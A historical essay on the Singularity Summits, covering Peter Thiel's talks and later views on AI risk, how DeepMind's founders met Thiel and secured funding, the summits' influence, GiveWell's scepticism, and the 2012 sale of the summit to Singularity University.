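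Vassar then asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. De Grey chose existential risks other than ageing, and Yudkowsky chose human rationality. Thiel, who had been a nationally ranked chess player, chose competition, which he said can be very good but can also crush people. He was glad computers had become better than people at chess, because it had taught him not to stress so much over the game.

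The one real disagreement was about how to persuade people. De Grey thought it important to embarrass those who defended ageing. Thiel preferred to explain his views patiently, because people may have deep-seated reasons for what they believe. The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel easily the most charming person on stage. Khan thought Thiel seemed "a little out of place".

### 2011: a society that hides its technology

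By 2011, slow progress was Thiel's main theme. He called his last summit talk "Back to the future". The Street's *Society Turned Against Tech, Thiel Says* (2011), the fullest account, reports that he argued society had become anti-technology and uncomfortable imagining the far future.

His examples were cultural. He said that Spock, in the original *Star Trek*, wanted to be less human and more Vulcan, while the android Data, in the later series, wanted to be more human and less logical. When someone in the audience asked about Apple's popularity, Thiel said that the iPad suited a society that distrusts technology and "attempts to hide technology from view". These examples are entertaining but weak evidence. People queued overnight for the iPad, which they would presumably not have done if they hated technology.

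The economic argument was stronger. Thiel distinguished globalisation, which spreads things that already work to new places, from technology, which creates new things. He said that even the phrase "developed world" implied that nothing more needed to happen there. He thought China could not keep becoming more like the United States without major innovation, because competition for scarce resources would lead to global conflict. In 2011, for example, Americans made up under 5% of the world's population and used about a fifth of its oil, so if everyone had used oil at the American rate, demand would have been more than four times as high.

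Cowen's talk at the same summit, "The Great Stagnation", shared its title with a short book he had published that year. Both men thought that progress had slowed since the early 1970s. Thiel dated the slowdown to the oil shock of 1973, a year he called "the last year of the fifties" in *No Death, No Taxes*, a profile of him. Cowen argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land and easy discoveries, while Thiel put more of the blame on culture in his talk. Thiel's explanation was more flattering to a hall full of enthusiasts, because it implied that a change of attitude might restart progress, whereas Cowen's implied that it would help only so much. Thiel told the audience that "the people in this room" would bring about the innovation the world needed. He ended up giving start-up advice, including that a company needs a compelling story to attract its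 twentieth employee.

### How much of this was about AI risk?

Thiel's view of the pace of change shifted a good deal between 2007 and 2011, but he continued to believe that muddling along was not an option. In each talk, he argued that either technology would deliver enormous growth or something terrible would happen, which he usually described as war, economic collapse or tyranny.

Thiel barely mentioned the danger of an AI with the wrong goals in his talks. In 2007, he raised the possibility that robots might steal your gold. In 2009, he listed robots as one of seven threats but passed over them in favour of a slow Singularity. The Street's report of his 2011 talk doesn't mention the danger, although MIRI's programme for that year lists a talk by Yudkowsky on "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence". Thiel was paying for research on the problem, so he evidently thought it deserved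 attention, but he didn't say so on stage.

Thiel reused the 2011 title for a lecture at Harvard in March 2015. In the abstract of *Back to the Future* (Thiel, 2015), he listed "will artificial intelligence replace humanity?" among "very long term nightmares". He thought the next twenty years mattered more, and that the question for that period was whether people would create enough new technology.

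### What Thiel has said about AI risk since 2024

Nine years later, Thiel no longer treated AI as a distant prospect. In *Political Theology* (2024), an interview with Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, he called large language models "a big breakthrough" and said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". He said much the same about AI and nuclear weapons in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (October 2024).

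But he told Cowen that a totalitarian world government was also an existential risk, and "at least as scary as the others". He said the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, would take power "by constantly talking about Armageddon", meaning that people frightened of extinction would accept a global state that promised to prevent it. His example was a 2019 essay by Bostrom, who had spoken on existential risk at the first summit. According to Thiel, Bostrom's answer to AI risk was effective global government, effective policing and control of the world's computing power. Thiel seems to have meant "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which Bostrom makes a more conditional argument about what it would take to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy.

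Thiel was also scathing about the movement that had grown up around the Institute. He compared "East Bay rationalists", the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, to Calvinists, because they distrusted human reason so much that they hoped at best to be "a little bit less wrong", presumably a dig at LessWrong. He grouped them with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. He suggested that the Chinese Communist Party wanted large language models to be stopped.

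He was more conflicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that August. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript on LessWrong, he disliked the effective altruists but thought "this time around they are winning the arguments". He said Silicon Valley was doing a poor job of explaining why AI would be good for ordinary people. If the best it could offer was a future in which humans went to the glue factory like horses, he added, that "probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

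He also qualified his old complaint about stagnation. If supersonic aircraft, nuclear reactors and weapons had all kept improving at their earlier pace, he said, the world might have blown itself up by now. He thought slow progress had "deeply deranged our society" but had also been partly protective. This was a large concession, because he had told the 2009 summit to worry most about the Singularity being late.

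Thiel did not become any keener on regulation. In closed-door lectures in Nashville in 2026, he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity and described regulation as a step toward "one world government" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). He had made a similar argument against Joy at the 2007 summit.

Thiel's own history of nuclear power is a problem for this view. He told Rogan that after India got the bomb in 1974, reactors seemed to require either an unfair double standard between countries or a world government. Instead, he said, regulators made new plants too expensive to build. Thiel thinks that was a bad outcome, and he may be right, but by his account regulation slowed a dangerous technology for fifty years without a world government.

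## What did the summits lead to, and why were they sold?

The best-documented result of the summits is Thiel's investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the August 2010 summit. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Legg talked about measuring intelligence. They needed money to start building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can.

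### How Hassabis reached Thiel

Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14. He had also tried to raise money in London in the late 1990s, for a video game company. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that one London financier gave Hassabis far too much to drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader.

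This time Hassabis went to California to meet Thiel. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history of the AI industry. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

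Hassabis met Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, where he noticed a chessboard in the living room. He knew Thiel loved the game, so he talked about chess instead of his company. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. A bishop can cross the board but reaches squares of only one colour, while a knight moves in short hops and can reach every square.

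Thiel was interested enough to invite Hassabis back the next day with Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman. They made their real pitch then, and Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. He was DeepMind's first major investor. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had decided "within the first meeting", although he had never invested outside the United States and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company far from Silicon Valley. The founders had to persuade him that they should stay in London.

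Mallaby said Hassabis met Thiel and tried out the chess line at the conference, then went to the house the next day. The *Times* account puts the chess conversation at the party and doesn't mention the summit. A party at Thiel's house during the summit weekend would explain both versions, and the 2007 summit had begun with drinks there. Thiel wasn't on the 2010 programme, so Hassabis is more likely to have found him at the house. Mallaby was summarising his book aloud and may have combined the two events.

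### What did the summit itself contribute?

Hassabis had been planning to approach Thiel for a year before the summit, so the summit did not give him the idea. It may not have been necessary for the introduction either. All three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, according to Metz and colleagues, and Yudkowsky could have introduced them to Thiel by email.

An email from a stranger in London is easy to ignore, but the summit gave Hassabis and Legg a reason to be in San Francisco and a place on stage beside established scientists. It was also one of the few places where a plan to build AGI would not have sounded absurd. Mallaby described the event as "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo", and such an event probably suited a company with no product.

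Mallaby also said that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to fund an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. If so, even a small influence from the summit could have mattered a lot. Mallaby's claim is hard to check, and stories about start-ups tend to present the first investor as the only possible one. Others invested later, including Elon Musk and a fund run by the Skype co-founder Tallinn, but by then DeepMind had Thiel's money and some work to show for it.

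The Institute's network therefore deserves more of the credit than the conference. Yudkowsky's introduction mattered because Thiel had been supporting his work for nearly five years. The summit was a convenient, and perhaps necessary, occasion to use that connection.

Mallaby said that Thiel got half the company for about $2 million, which would have valued DeepMind at about $4 million. Google paid roughly $650 million for it less than four years later. Thiel's profit is unclear, since he had stopped putting money in and later investors would have diluted his stake. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, says that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the complaint about price but thought that calling DeepMind too mainstream "sounds bizarre" for 2012.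 Mallaby said that Thiel's partners had kept asking where the product was.

### Did the Institute help to start the race it feared?

Thiel and his firm invested more in DeepMind in 2010 than his foundation ever gave the Institute. The Institute, which worried that people would build AGI before they knew how to make it safe, had helped to finance a company that set out to build it.

The founders saw no contradiction, because they believed they could protect the world by understanding the risks. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to "mitigate the downsides", not to stop or pause the technology. The founders acted on this when they sold the company. Facebook offered them more money, but Google accepted their two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI.

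The conditions did not prevent a race. Hassabis met Musk around 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars partly as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, but he was no longer an investor after Google bought the company. In August 2015 DeepMind's ethics board held its first meeting next to Musk's office at SpaceX. By the end of the year, Musk had helped to found OpenAI as a rival, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic.

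Not all of this can be traced to a party in August 2010. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in pictures, and Google outbid Baidu to hire them for $44 million. They owed nothing to Thiel or the summits. Even without DeepMind, large companies would have competed to build advanced AI, though perhaps a few years later and with different people in charge. Whether the investment made the world safer depends on whether DeepMind's founders were more careful than whoever would have taken their place, and on how much they sped up everyone's work.

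### Press, recruits and academics

Most of the other claims for the summits come from the Institute. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, thanked Vassar for building the summit into a "valuable cultural asset". He also credited Vassar with nearly doubling the Institute's budget from 2009 to 2011, helping to get it into "many top media outlets", and befriending academics. Muehlhauser was thanking a former boss, so this is unlikely to be a cautious estimate, and he didn't say how much of it Vassar had achieved through the summit.

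The academic connections are the most convincing part. Muehlhauser named three people:

- David Chalmers, whose two papers on the Singularity introduced the subject to mainstream philosophers.
- Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had begun writing about AI safety for a general audience.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist with a forthcoming book that had a section on the Singularity.

For Chalmers, there is also evidence outside the newsletter. In the first of his papers, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 summit had spurred him to think further about these issues. He had already been interested in them since he was a student, and the summit gave him a reason to work the ideas out properly.

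The summits may also have reached academia through a textbook. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, according to Timelines. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 summit, but he could equally have come across Yudkowsky's work elsewhere. The Institute did not claim the textbook as a result of the conference in its newsletters from the time of the sale.

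The evidence for the summits' influence is weaker in Tegmark's case. He spoke at the 2011 summit on "The Future of Life: A Cosmic Perspective", and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. Tallinn, another co-founder, spoke at the 2012 summit. The summits probably helped the two men get to know the same people, but this falls well short of showing that the new institute would not have existed without the summits. Muehlhauser, writing before it was founded, credited Vassar personally with the relationship with Tegmark, and Tallinn was already a donor to the Singularity Institute by 2010.

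The case that the summits brought in recruits is even weaker. Muehlhauser wrote that Vassar's most significant contribution might be a "street-level movement", meaning local groups that met in person. Vassar began building one in New York in 2006–07. Some of its early members, including Willey and the researcher Carl Shulman, joined the Institute's staff. In the Bay Area, the visiting fellows programme served a similar purpose, and many of the fellows had first found the Institute through LessWrong.

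Even one of the summit's volunteers, Ethan Dickinson, had become interested in rationality through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction rather than the summits. The Singularity Institute thanked him in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) for transcribing videos of the 2012 talks, one of which had brought him close to tears.

### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky was troubled that a large audience and famous speakers were not evidence that the Institute was making anyone safer. But he thought the subject was important. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he said he planned to attend the summit despite his doubts, and wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed it off.

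Two weeks after the summit, he was still unconvinced. He wrote in the comments that he had discussed many ideas for directly reducing existential risk and did not believe any of them would do more good than ordinary charity. It bothered him that the arguments seemed to work equally well regardless of the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. He preferred projects with visible results in the short or medium term, because those results could prove them wrong.

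Nick Beckstead, a reader who thought the risks deserved more weight, answered with a calculation. In some American swing states, a voter has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and people don't usually consider it foolish to vote. Suppose that a donor had the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average the donor would cut the risk by

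1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

With about 7 billion people alive, that would be worth seven lives, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve it.

Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but he had no sense of how likely success was, beyond a feeling that it was very unlikely. He compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that you feel obliged to hand over your wallet, however unlikely the story is. Beckstead replied that people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum even when they can't say exactly what it is.

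Beckstead was right that a rough minimum would be enough, but he had to assume one. A donor to the Institute would have needed a reason to think that its particular work met that minimum. The summits did not provide that reason, because they could show that people were listening but not that this would lead anyone to build safer AI.

In January 2012, Karnofsky said he still held all the views in his original post. He also worried about whether the Institute could make use of more money. In their first interview, staff had given him the impression that it could not. They later implied that it could, but showed no interest in explaining how. That May, he published a longer critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute.

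### The sale

In late 2011, months before that critique, Singularity University approached the Institute about buying the summit. The two sides took about a year to close the deal, and the Institute ran one more summit in the meantime, in October 2012. They announced the sale on 6 December 2012.

When Singularity University bought the conference, it also got the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute had moved its main website to that address only in June. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising post from the day of the announcement, listed the redesigned site among the year's accomplishments. It also told donors that the Institute would soon need a new name and another website.

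Muehlhauser said in Singularity University's press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that a new name for the Institute would prevent confusion between the two organisations. The Institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and opened its new site, intelligence.org, in February. The old address redirected visitors to the new site until at least July, and by 4 August Singularity University was running the old address.

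Neither side announced the price. Muehlhauser told supporters only that it was "a sizable chunk of funding". MIRI posts its tax returns and accountants' reviews for 2012 and 2013, which are the most likely places to find a figure. Since the conference made little profit, the sale could have made sense even at a modest price. If the summit had made a profit of $30,000 a year, for example, a $300,000 sale would have brought in ten years' profit and freed the staff from organising the event.

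Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" of researchers and could not pay for daily operations, so the Institute was asking for donations on the day it announced the sale. Eight donors, not including Thiel, had offered to match gifts up to $115,000. The drive was due to end on 5 January, but the Institute extended it to 20 January, and had raised $93,000 when it sent that month's newsletter.

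### Why the Institute gave up its best-known event

The Institute said that after 12 years of building a movement, it could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It said it had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, "if we can afford to hire them". This was at last a fairly clear answer to Karnofsky's question about what more money would do.

The announcement was a little too triumphant. In the same fundraising post, the Institute said it would "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch a Friendly AI team, which suggests that it did not yet have enough. Its recent evidence came from a one-week workshop in November, when Yudkowsky and three mathematically minded colleagues, including Paul Christiano, worked on a single problem. They estimated that their progress was worth one to three papers. The workshop mainly tested how large a team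 should be and whether the problem was tractable, so it was a sensible but small first step.

The Institute did change direction, though, and the change began before there was a buyer. In its August 2011 plan, the Institute ranked research first among its priorities for the following year and running the summit fourth. In April 2013 the renamed organisation said it would put less effort into outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It held three more research workshops by September. At about the same time as it gave up the summit, the Institute also moved another large public project, rationality training, to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality.

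Some supporters welcomed the sale. Joshua Fox, a research associate at the Institute, called the summit "always off-topic" and said it resembled Singularity University more than the Institute. His remark is unfair to the 2007 event, but it fits the broader programmes that followed. Their breadth helped draw crowds, but it also meant that a growing share of the work went into subjects the Institute had no plans to research.

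Staffing was another reason for the sale. Vassar had resigned as head of the Institute more than a year earlier, and Willey, the summit's organiser, married and moved to Michigan at the end of 2012. The newsletter gave both her move and the sale as reasons for her departure. To keep running the summits, the Institute would have had to find a new organiser, when it wanted to spend its money on mathematicians.

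### After the sale

Singularity University promised a larger summit on the subjects it taught, including AI, robotics, energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. The Institute was to remain a co-producer "in some succeeding years". But according to Timelines, Singularity University did not continue the summit's original tradition, and there is no sign that MIRI co-produced another one.

Timelines names a different successor, EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement. EA Global kept some of the summit's character, and Amy Willey Labenz, who had organised the summit, also organised EA Global in some years.
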